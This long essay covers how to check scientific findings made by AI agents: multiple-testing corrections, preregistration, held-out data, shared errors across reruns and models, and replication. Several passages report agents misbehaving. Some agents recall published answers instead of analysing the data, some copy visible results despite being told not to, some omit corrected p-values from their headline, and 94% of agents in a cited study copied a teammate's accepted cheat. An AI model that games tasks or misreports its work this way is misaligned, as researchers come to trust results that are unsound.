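Agents often notice that they have run many tests and correct for them. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. It works well for the agent with 20 outcomes, where it turns a p-value of 0.01 into 0.20, close to the exact answer of 0.18. But that agent has a fixed list of tests, whereas an agent that explores freely would have run different tests if the data had been different. A valid list for that agent must include every analysis it might have reported.

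On the minimum-wage data, Sol counted 26 tests, and adjusting for them raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. In replays on subsamples, its count ranged from 6 to 194. A count of 6 would have given an adjusted p-value of 0.16, and a count of 38 or more would have given 1. The replays together produced 129 different analyses, so Sol's count of 26 was too low for a valid correction, even though it was enough to make the result non-significant.

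Agents also tend to leave the correction out of the headline. The table covers the significant findings from the simulated trials without effects.

| Agent | Median number of tests stated | Applied a correction | Gave the corrected p-value in the opening | Gave no concrete reason for doubt in the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 90 | 58% | 7% | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 312 | 100% | 25% | 70% |
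| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 342 | 100% | 7% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 378 | 96% | 10% | 35% |

Sonnet and Opus warned in more than half of their openings that the finding failed, for example because it was consistent with chance. This helps a person reading the report but not software that collects p-values, because the agents always returned an uncorrected p-value for their main finding.

Correcting for the number of tests can also discard real effects. Sol reported the same analysis on 49 simulated datasets that contained a real effect. Its own treatment of the p-value kept 30 of these findings, while a correction based on how often Sol selected that analysis kept 39. Gunsilius and colleagues computed this correction from fresh simulated datasets, which are not available for real data, so replays might not do as well.

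### The cost of replays

The corrections took 640 replays for each simulated dataset, 1,000 for immigration and 3,000 for each minimum-wage model. At a dollar or two each, 3,000 replays cost $3,000 to $6,000, which is affordable for an important claim but not for every result an agent produces.

The method isn't feasible for the Kosmos breakpoint. A single Kosmos run contains about 200 smaller agent runs, and with only ten patients, a tenth of the sample is one man. Replays would also omit the step in which people picked this finding from the reports. However, a multiplier of 3 would be enough to raise the breakpoint's p-value from 0.017 to above 0.05.

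### Fixing the analysis in advance

If nobody can change the analysis after seeing the data, there is no selection to correct. Researchers often preregister their studies, recording the hypothesis and the analysis before they collect data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that this does not bind people who use a language model for the analysis, because they can run it, look at the result and immediately revise the plan. It proposes registering the analysis for a model that has not been released yet.

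*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that cheap runs make preregistration more necessary, because high costs used to discourage people from trying one analysis after another. This is its reply to some researchers' doubt that preregistration is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. The paper also discusses the objection that strict plans discourage the unplanned exploration behind some important findings.

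*CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for brain-imaging research in which an agent writes an analysis plan and the software locks it before reading any outcomes. Fixed rules then check the number of tests, differences between scanners and sites, the sample size, alternative analyses, and replication in a second group of people. The system accepted at most 3% of 150 deliberately flawed claims, compared with 23 to 38% for other methods. But the flaws violated the same requirements that the rules check, which makes them easier to catch than unfamiliar mistakes.

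The strictest version also withheld 59% of the claims that the scientific literature supports. Of these, 87% had failed to replicate in the second group, so some may be false and others may have needed more data. On further data the system had set aside, 25% of the claims it had confirmed passed all the checks, compared with 3% of those it had withheld.

Fixing only the question greatly reduces false findings. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that searched for background variables to adjust for, while the treatment and the outcome stayed the same. After ten rounds of looking at results, the agents reported a false effect in 11.1% of experiments, compared with 7.5% for their first analysis. The 11.1% rate is still too high, but it is far below the rates for agents that could choose what to report.

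### Holding data back

Another remedy is to let the agent explore part of the data and test its finding once on the rest. The agent can search freely, but the final test has fewer observations. In the employment simulation, a planned test on half the participants would detect the smaller effect about 50% of the time and the larger one about 86% of the time. The replay correction has almost the same detection rates (49% and 88%) but needs hundreds of agent runs instead of one. The split's rates assume that the agent picks the right outcome from the first half, so in practice the split would do somewhat worse.

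He and colleagues avoid this loss in randomized experiments by releasing the data in batches. The software locks the analysis of each batch before revealing its outcomes, which the agent can then use to improve the analysis of the next batch. Every observation contributes to the final estimate. False positives fell to 6.8%, and in experiments with a real effect the confidence intervals were 13 to 17% narrower than without adjustment. When the agent instead searched on three of ten batches and tested on the other seven, the intervals were 2 to 7% wider than without adjustment. The method needs known treatment probabilities and a fixed question, so it would not help an agent that is looking for something to report.

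Held-out data provide an independent test only once. If an agent sees that its finding failed, revises it and tests again, it is searching the held-out data too. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) limits this problem by controlling what the analyst learns from the held-out data. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a result from the exploration data with the same result in the held-out data. If the two are close, it confirms only that; otherwise, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. The algorithm builds on the group's earlier paper, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), which used differential privacy, a technique that stops any answer from depending much on one record.

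In a simpler rule from the 2015 paper, the threshold for the final test depends on how much information the agent has received about the held-out data. Five yes-or-no answers have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, so a final test at a threshold of 0.05/32 ≈ 0.0016 keeps the risk of a false positive below 5%, however the agent used the answers. Each further question doubles the number of combinations and so halves the threshold.

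Thresholdout allows far more questions, but it assumes independent observations and works best with large datasets. The ten patients in the Kosmos data are too few. Setting half of them aside would have left about 22 pools to confirm the breakpoint. That is no longer possible because Kosmos and the researchers have seen all ten.

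## Errors that runs share

A finding selected from many tests comes back on every rerun because the data have not changed. Runs can also share a mislabelled column, the agent's usual way of handling outliers, or a published answer that the model has memorised, and any of these can lead every run to the same false conclusion.

### The argument from agreement

People who rely on reruns usually have an argument like this in mind:

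1. The runs all support the claim.
2. If the claim were false, they would probably not all support it.
3. So the claim is probably true.

Anyone can check that the runs agree by reading their reports. But the argument depends mostly on the second premise, and the reruns provide no evidence for it. That premise is plausible if each run makes its own mistakes, because separate mistakes rarely lead to the same wrong answer, but it fails if a single cause can produce the same error in every run.

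Bayes' rule shows how much depends on this. Suppose 20% of the claims an agent puts forward are true, and each run supports a true claim with probability 0.95 and a false one with probability 0.3. If the runs err independently, all five support a true claim with probability 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77 and a false one with probability 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024. After five supporting verdicts, the probability that the claim is true is

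0.2 × 0.77 / (0.2 × 0.77 + 0.8 × 0.0024) ≈ 0.99

Suppose a shared error makes unanimous support 95% likely for a true claim and 60% likely for a false one. The same calculation then gives a 0.28 probability that the claim is true, slightly above the starting 0.2. The table adds two cases in between.

| How the runs err | All five support a true claim | All five support a false claim | Probability that the claim is true |
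|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 77% | 0.24% | 0.99 |
| Independently, except that 5% of false claims fool every run | 77% | 5.2% | 0.79 |
| Every run repeats the verdict of the first | 95% | 30% | 0.44 |
| A shared error fools most runs | 95% | 60% | 0.28 |

The agent in the last row is less accurate as well as less independent. If all five runs support the same 60% of false claims, each run must support at least 60% of them.

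In the second row, shared errors are rare but account for nearly all the false claims that get five supporting verdicts. Ten agreeing runs would be no better than five, giving a probability of 0.75.

### The effective number of runs

If the errors of any two runs have a correlation of r, then n runs are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. The formula comes from survey sampling, where it corrects for interviewing people who resemble each other, such as neighbours. Averaging n unrelated errors divides their variance by n, but averaging correlated errors divides it only by this smaller number. At r = 0.6, ten runs are worth 10/6.4 ≈ 1.6 independent runs. Even a thousand would be worth only 1.7, because the formula can never exceed 1/r.

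Estimating r requires many claims already known to be true or false. Reruns on a single claim aren't enough, because they look the same whether all the runs are right or all are wrong.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how strongly errors correlate among nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature left the equivalent number of independent models at about 2.2, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9.

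Some of the items are ambiguous, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. But people's errors were less alike. By a rough estimate, ten people would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on such tasks.

The formula can also underestimate the chance that a unanimous verdict is wrong, because it uses only the average correlation between pairs. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two of them. All three could be wrong together anywhere from 0% to 25% of the time, compared with 12.5% if their errors were fully independent. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times as many as the correlations between pairs predicted. With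 so few problems, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.4.

### Faulty data and habitual methods

A fault in a data file affects every run that uses the file. In the released immigration data, for instance, some respondents are listed under the wrong country, and rerunning the analysis would not correct this. Errors made in preparing the data before the agent starts also affect every run. To find such faults, someone has to check the original records or prepare the file again separately.

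An agent's habits also persist from run to run, like GPT-5.2's use of linear trends in the finance task. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compared 20 of the human teams from the immigration study with 20 runs of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and 20 runs of OpenAI's, Codex, and found a habit that affected the results more visibly.

| Analysts | Significant negative results | Significant positive results |
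|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 22.1% | 19.4% |
| Codex | 23.4% | 15.8% |
| Claude Code | 19.3% | 3.8% |

Someone who had rerun only Claude Code would have concluded that these data rarely show a positive effect.

Runs can leave out the same methods even when their results differ. In a pilot study for *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), agents disagreed about as much as human teams, but they tried a narrower range of choices and never used some of the methods people had used. So a wide spread of results doesn't mean the runs covered the reasonable alternatives.

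### The same 184 missing eyes

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, checked an agent's code against a published analysis. The data covered 7,802 eyes treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London for a form of macular degeneration, which damages central vision. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to estimate how long eyes took to reach good vision, how long they kept it, and how long they took to decline to poor vision. It received a detailed plan in nine runs, and in another nine it wrote its own plan from only the definitions of these outcomes. Each set of nine had three runs on each of three versions of the Claude software.

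The published analysis of the time to good vision included 5,978 eyes, but seven of the nine runs without a supplied plan included only 5,794. Their code used a strict inequality, which left out the 184 eyes exactly on the boundary. The error occurred in all six runs on two of the three software versions. The instructions did not specify how to treat the boundary, so its treatment depended on the model's default.

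This error made little difference, since the median time to good vision was 2.03 to 2.04 years with or without the 184 missing eyes. But the seven runs would have agreed just as well if including them had changed the answer.

The detailed plan mostly fixed the problem, and seven of the eight completed runs included the right number of eyes. But all eight made a different error. They included the number of injections in the statistical model, although the plan instructed them to leave it out and explained why. Four of these runs still came within 0.01 of the published hazard ratio for initial vision, 1.434, while the other four got between 1.22 and 1.26. A close match to the published ratio therefore did not show that a run had followed the plan.

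The published analysis was flawed too, because its code treated two eyes from the same patient as unrelated, which can make margins of error too small. The agents made the same mistake without having seen that code, so their agreement with the human researchers was not evidence that this part of the analysis was right. The agents also failed to test a central assumption of the model, which several variables violated. When Wu and colleagues later asked for that test, 17 of 18 runs carried it out, so the agent could do it but did not by default.

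### Remembered answers

If a model's training data included a finding, its runs may agree because they all repeat it from that data. In pilot runs on the red-card data, Bertran and colleagues found that some agents reported the published findings from memory instead of analyzing the file.

One way to test whether an agent is remembering a published result is to withhold the data. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) gave an agent only the reference to a paper and its main claim, then asked for the effect size. It flagged a study as possibly remembered if the answer came within 0.05 standard deviations of the published value, and found that memory had little influence on its overall results. *ReplicationBench* (2025), a test based on astrophysics papers, instead prevented agents from running code, and they still gave the right answer in up to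 9% of cases.

Agents that rarely recall a published answer may still make an educated guess at it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examined agents that try to work out what the parts of a language model do. There were few plausible answers, so an agent could often come close to the published one without running an experiment.

A model can also have memorized a result without using it. When Wu and colleagues asked Claude about the eye study without providing any files, it gave the published figure of 5,978 eyes from memory. Its runs still reported 5,794, which shows that this number came from the runs' own code.

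The Kosmos breakpoint has been public since November 2025, so it may be in the training data of any model trained after that. An open rerun would now need an older model or a data file with disguised protein names.

### Answers in the prompt or in other runs

The confirmatory prompts for the Kosmos breakpoint included its position, and agents can copy an answer they are shown. *ReplicationBench* normally hides the numerical results in each paper. When it left them visible, some agents scored at least 15 to 20% higher because they copied the values instead of computing them, even though the prompt forbade copying.

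A user can check whether the agent is following the prompt by giving some runs the opposite claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". A model that accepts both has made a mistake, which a user can detect without knowing which statement is true. For the breakpoint, some runs could test whether the decline speeds up after 0.5754 and others whether it slows down. If both groups supported the claim they received, the agent would be following the prompt.

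The check misses any run that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that it caught 30 to 78% of the false statements that two models had both accepted, depending on the dataset.

Runs can also influence each other if they share files or messages. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that 94% of agents cheated on a programming task after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5, however, never copied the cheat.

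### Using a different model

Different models often make the same mistakes, so rerunning the analysis on another company's model may not reveal an error. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

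In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. With errors that strongly correlated, three models provide only as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

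Models from the same family (usually one company) share slightly more errors than models from different families. The first two rows of this table come from Chen, the third from Kohli, and the last two from Gorbett and colleagues, who used two kinds of probe (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity).

| Task | Correlation within families | Correlation across families |
|---|---|---|
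| Mixed knowledge and mathematics questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Harder knowledge questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Relations between sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| True or false claims, mass-mean probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| True or false claims, logistic probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Based on the figures in the top row, five models from one family are equivalent to 1.6 independent models, and five from different families to 1.8.

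The accuracy of the second model usually matters more than its family. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of r, the probability that both accept a given false claim is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two runs each have a 30% error rate, and the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.36. The probability that both are wrong is then 17%. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces that probability to 14%, while halving both error rates and keeping r at 0.36 reduces it to 7%. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, choosing models from different families lowered the rate of shared false acceptance from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of probe and raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other.

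These measurements come mostly from short questions with fixed answers, and many of the models are old. Faulty answer keys can also inflate them, because models that all give the correct answer will seem to share an error if the key is wrong. An open-ended analysis can go wrong in many more ways, so two models may be less likely to reach the same wrong result. The contrast between Claude Code and Codex on the immigration data suggests that trying another company's agent is worth the small cost. If its result matches the first, though, that should count for less than a match from a second independent analysis.

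### Mistakes that agreement does rule out

Agreement between reruns still protects against accidents in a single run. In the eye study, one run split the patients' records into 83,088 intervals instead of 35,949. This raised the model's concordance from about 0.75 to 0.87, which made it look better at prediction than it was. The run also got the direction of an effect wrong, reporting that eyes with better initial vision kept good vision for a shorter time. Wu and colleagues note that nobody could have detected the splitting error from that run's output alone. Comparing it with the other runs would have raised suspicion, because none of them reported a concordance above 0.76.

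Agreement is also some evidence of correctness in general. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 students collected 50 answers to each of their assigned questions from models in the GPT-4.1 family. Agreement among the answers correlated positively with correctness in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and test, but only weakly to moderately (0.20 to 0.59). In Kohli's experiment, the majority answer was right 90.9% of the time when all nine models agreed and 63.1% when they did not.

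Runs can agree with each other and still often be wrong. On difficult science questions where at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. In a smaller test of Claude Opus 4.7, the figure was 36%. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for every student who tried them, even though the students wrote their own prompts. Ding suspects that a few of these questions have faulty answer keys.

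The first few runs provide most of the protection against chance errors. At r = 0.6, five runs are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and ten are equivalent to 1.6. A user would learn more by giving the agent the opposite claim, disguising the variable names or requiring a different method than by running the same prompt five more times.

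## Tests on new data

Suppose a second hospital tests the ferritin finding on its own patients, using one analysis chosen in advance. If ferritin has no connection with recovery, a sound test will give a significant result in the claimed direction only 2.5% of the time. The number of measurements the agent tried on the first 60 patients doesn't change this rate, because that search had no effect on the second hospital's patients.

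One such test can be worth more than any number of reruns. Take an agent whose claims are true 20% of the time, and whose runs share errors so often that five supporting verdicts raise that probability only to 0.28. If the second hospital has enough patients to detect a true effect 80% of the time, a significant result in the claimed direction raises the probability from 0.2 to

0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.025) ≈ 0.89

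A failed test lowers the probability to 0.05. A failed test in a smaller study, which would detect a true effect only 30% of the time, lowers it only to 0.15. These figures assume that the new test doesn't repeat a flaw in the original.

### What new data can share with the old

Ferritin also rises when the body is inflamed. Perhaps patients who arrived with an infection had high ferritin and healed slowly, while ferritin itself had no effect on healing. Infection would then be a confounder, a third factor that affects both measurements and makes them look connected. Some new datasets can expose a problem like this better than others.

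| Source of new data | What it tests | What it can share with the original |
|---|---|---|
| A held-back part of the same sample | Whether the pattern holds in other patients | The confounder, the laboratories, the units and the record keeping |
| Another group's dataset | Whether the pattern depends on one place or team | The confounder, the definition of the score and the type of measurement |
| Another type of measurement | Whether the instrument created the pattern | The confounder, and the patients if nobody recruits new ones |
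| An experiment | Whether changing the supposed cause changes the outcome | A faulty measure of the outcome |

A false pattern caused by mixed units would not recur in data from a second hospital with a single laboratory. But infection could create a false pattern in both hospitals' data, and a better ferritin test would not remove it. Lowering ferritin in randomly chosen patients would show whether ferritin affects recovery. However, researchers often have to experiment on animals or cells, which may not respond as patients do.

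Testing the Kosmos breakpoint requires neurons from new brains. The test could reuse the same ten proteins without selection bias, because a chance pattern in the first ten brains can't affect new ones. But the score may not measure what its name suggests, since most of the ten proteins belong to basement membranes, thin sheets of matrix that surround blood vessels, among other things. If the later pools contained fewer scraps of blood vessel, the score would fall without any change in the matrix around the neurons, and new samples cut out in the same way could repeat the pattern. The RNA data make this a less likely explanation for the decline, but they provide no evidence about the bend.

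Kosmos's claim that the loss of flippases leads microglia to engulf ageing neurons is causal, so it needs an experiment. In the human data, Mitchener and colleagues found that flippase genes became less active in the entorhinal cortex but not in the superior frontal gyrus, a region affected later. The claim predicts this difference, but tau could also reduce flippases and activate microglia separately. The datasets record RNA, so they can't show whether the "eat-me" signal reached the outside of the cells. Staining for the signal would test that step, and restoring flippases in old mice would test whether their loss causes the engulfment.

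### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tested claims from 164 published papers on new data and judged the results by 13 criteria. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on the criterion. The strictest criterion required the new confidence interval to contain the original estimate, so a replication could fail by finding a larger effect. The most lenient required only that the old and new evidence be significant when combined, so the original result counted towards its own confirmation. Anyone who chose the criterion after seeing the results could call many of these replications either a success or a failure.

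The criterion should also specify a direction. Kosmos also proposed that a genetic variant protects against type 2 diabetes through a gene called SSR1. Mitchener and colleagues checked this against a public database that links predicted gene activity to disease. They reported that SSR1 was the only nearby gene with an association stronger than 5 in absolute value, and interpreted this as a link with higher risk. The value was −7.2, which by the usual convention means that people with higher predicted activity have lower risk. The database may use a different convention, but if it doesn't, the check contradicts the paper's interpretation. If they had stated the expected sign beforehand, they would have had to resolve this.

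A plan for testing the breakpoint would also have to specify the number of brains. The p-value of 0.017 corresponds to an estimate about 2.4 standard errors from zero. If the true change in slope were as large as the estimate, ten new brains would give a significant result about two-thirds of the time, and 14 would give one 80% of the time. But estimates that researchers report because they are significant tend to be too large, since they often reached significance partly by chance. In Tyner and colleagues' replications, the median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. If the true change in slope were likewise 40% of the estimate, ten new brains would detect it 16% of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 86 brains.

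### Reproducing and replicating human research

These replications were part of SCORE, a project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. It sampled papers published from 2009 to 2018 in the social and behavioural sciences and tested them in three ways. The rates in the table come from the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

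| Test | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility: same data, same analysis | 143 | 54% of papers matched precisely, and 74% at least approximately |
| Robustness: same data, other defensible analyses | 100 | 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite |
| Replicability: new data | 164 | 49% of papers gave a significant result with the original pattern |

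Miske and colleagues counted a result as approximately reproduced if the numbers were within 15% of the originals and any p-value was within 0.05. When the original researchers had shared both data and code, 91% of papers met this standard, but only 38% did when the team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

The difference between reanalyzing old data and testing on new data is clearest in the size of effects. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 110 articles from leading journals. More than 85% of the claims were computationally reproducible, and 72% of the significant estimates remained significant in the same direction under other analyses. The median effect in these reanalyses was 99% of the published one. When Tyner and colleagues used new data, the median effect fell from 0.28 to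 0.13 in economics and from 0.16 to 0.05 in political science. The comparison is rough because the two projects examined different papers, and Tyner and colleagues replicated only 24 in economics and 15 in political science. But it suggests that an effect can stay almost the same size under many changes of method and still shrink by half or more in new data.

The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, so small sample sizes don't explain most of the failures. The effects shrank partly because Tyner and colleagues replicated only positive results. Some effects may also differ between populations or have changed over time, so a failed replication doesn't prove that the original claim was false.

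Researchers can often replicate a claim without collecting new data. Tyner and colleagues tested 66 of the 164 papers on existing data that the original study had not used, and 51% replicated, compared with 48% of the papers for which they collected new data. This matters for AI agents, which can analyze an existing dataset far more easily than they can recruit patients.

### Does passing one test predict passing another?

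If reproducible or robust results were much more likely to replicate, a cheap check on the original data could partly replace an expensive new study. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* compared the three measures in pairs and found correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. Only one is positive, so at least one of reproducibility and robustness was not positively correlated with replicability. The other had a correlation with replicability of at most 0.30, which would account for 9% of the variation. The correlation between reproducibility and robustness is probably inaccurate, because the project chose papers for robustness tests partly according to whether they had been reproducible.

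Among the fields, education had the highest replication rate (63%) and the lowest reproducibility rate (25%), while economics had the lowest replication rate (43%) and nearly the highest reproducibility rate (70%). The education figures are based on few papers, but they show that poor record keeping and false claims are separate problems. A paper's claim can be true even if nobody can reproduce its numbers, and it can be false even if the code is flawless, because the sample may be unrepresentative by chance.

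Predicting whether a finding will replicate is not yet a reliable substitute for testing it on new data either. In a project that began in 2019, two methods of collecting human forecasts correctly predicted 76% and 78% of replication outcomes by their best-performing measures, according to the Center for Open Science. None of the project's three automated systems was consistently effective, but given the project's age, that result may not apply to current language models.

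### From human research to AI findings

AI-made findings may well reproduce more often than the papers in SCORE. Kosmos links each data-based statement to the notebook that produced it, so anyone with the dataset can rerun the code. The 91% rate for papers with data and code is therefore a better comparison than the overall rate of 74%.

The replication rate could be lower than 49% because an agent can search thousands of proteins and report the few patterns that stand out, whereas many of the human studies tested a specific hypothesis. But an agent that locks its analysis before seeing the outcomes could do better than researchers who did not. The 49% comes from surveys, experiments and economic data, not from proteins in neurons, so it can't serve as an estimate for Kosmos.

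Success on the original data still should not count as a forecast of success on new data. Small samples and selective reporting, among other causes, can make a finding fail on new data, whether an agent or a person did the analysis.

### The expert check of 102 Kosmos statements

Mitchener and colleagues asked scientists to judge the accuracy of 102 statements from three Kosmos reports without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The scientists judged 79.4% of the statements to be accurate.

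| Type of statement | What the scientists did | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Repeated the analysis on the same dataset with their own code | 85.5% |
| Literature | Looked for support in published papers | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | Judged whether the conclusion followed from the results | 57.9% |

The percentages work out to 47 of 55 data statements, 23 of 28 literature statements and 11 of 19 interpretations passing. With so few interpretations, the 95% confidence interval for their pass rate runs from about 34% to 80%, even before accounting for their coming from only three reports.

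The 85.5% is a reproduction rate, because the scientists used the same data as Kosmos. It measures how often Kosmos described those data correctly, not how often the same pattern would appear in other mice or patients. One supported statement concerned betaine and carnosine, two substances in the brains of cooled mice. When Kosmos adjusted for a third substance, the correlation between them fell from 0.910 to 0.744 and was no longer significant (p = 0.149). A scientist reproduced these numbers exactly.

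Every number in the statement is correct, but the data can't show that adjusting for the third substance weakened the correlation. There were only six cooled mice, and a 95% interval for the adjusted correlation runs from about −0.40 to 0.98, which includes the original 0.910.

A rejected interpretation from the same study shows another way an agent can go wrong. Kosmos found that a type of unsaturated fat made up 31.0% of a group of membrane lipids in cooled mice and 30.0% in mice that had the same neurons activated but were kept warm. It suggested that the membranes had adapted to the cold. But the control mice, at 30.6%, did not differ significantly from either group, and nearly two-thirds of the gap between the cooled and warm mice was between the controls and the warm mice, neither of which had cooled down. The scientist also doubted that such a small change would affect how the membranes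 worked.

Close agreement between analysts doesn't show that their explanation is right. For the 15 metabolites that stood out most in the cooled mice, Kosmos's estimates of the change matched the human researchers' almost perfectly (R² = 0.998). Kosmos also argued that the brain was recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA rather than making new ones. Testing that claim would require measurements over time to show how fast each pathway was running, but the data recorded only how much of each substance was present at one moment.

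The 57.9% may be too high, because the scientists had to assume that the results behind each interpretation were correct. If errors of analysis and interpretation were unrelated, and each interpretation depended on one result, only about half of the interpretations (0.855 × 0.579 ≈ 0.50) would follow from a reproducible result. A rejected interpretation could still be true, because the scientists judged only whether the evidence supported it. Mitchener and colleagues think the rate was low probably because Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable.

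### Can an agent run the replication?

To replicate a finding, an agent must follow the original method closely without being guided by the original result. Kohler and colleagues tested part of this skill with 48 social-science papers that people had verified as reproducible. They gave agents the data and a description of the methods but withheld the results and original code. For the three best agents, more than 85% of the regression coefficients had the same sign as the published ones, and more than 70% fell within the published 95% confidence intervals.

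Most errors occurred because papers described their methods incompletely. Fewer occurred because agents misunderstood or ignored the description. In early versions of the experiment, agents that could see the results often copied them. Someone who asks an agent to replicate the breakpoint should therefore provide a complete plan but leave out the value 0.5754.

Since all 48 papers were reproducible, the experiment couldn't show whether agents recognise a finding that fails. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) describes ReplicatorBench, which includes studies that did not replicate. Agents must register a plan, carry it out and interpret the result, and the benchmark scores each stage. However, Kohler and colleagues point out that the agents can read the original paper, including the answer, even in the version that withholds the code.

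Human supervision seems to help, though the best comparison so far only covers how well teams assess reproducibility. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, found that people using AI did this better than AI-led teams, but no better than people working without AI.

For a new dataset with the same structure, the safest approach is to run the locked analysis code and let the agent handle only what has changed, such as column names and file formats. A person should check those changes before anyone sees the result. Repeated runs can help catch one-off mistakes in matching the columns, which could make a true finding fail the test.
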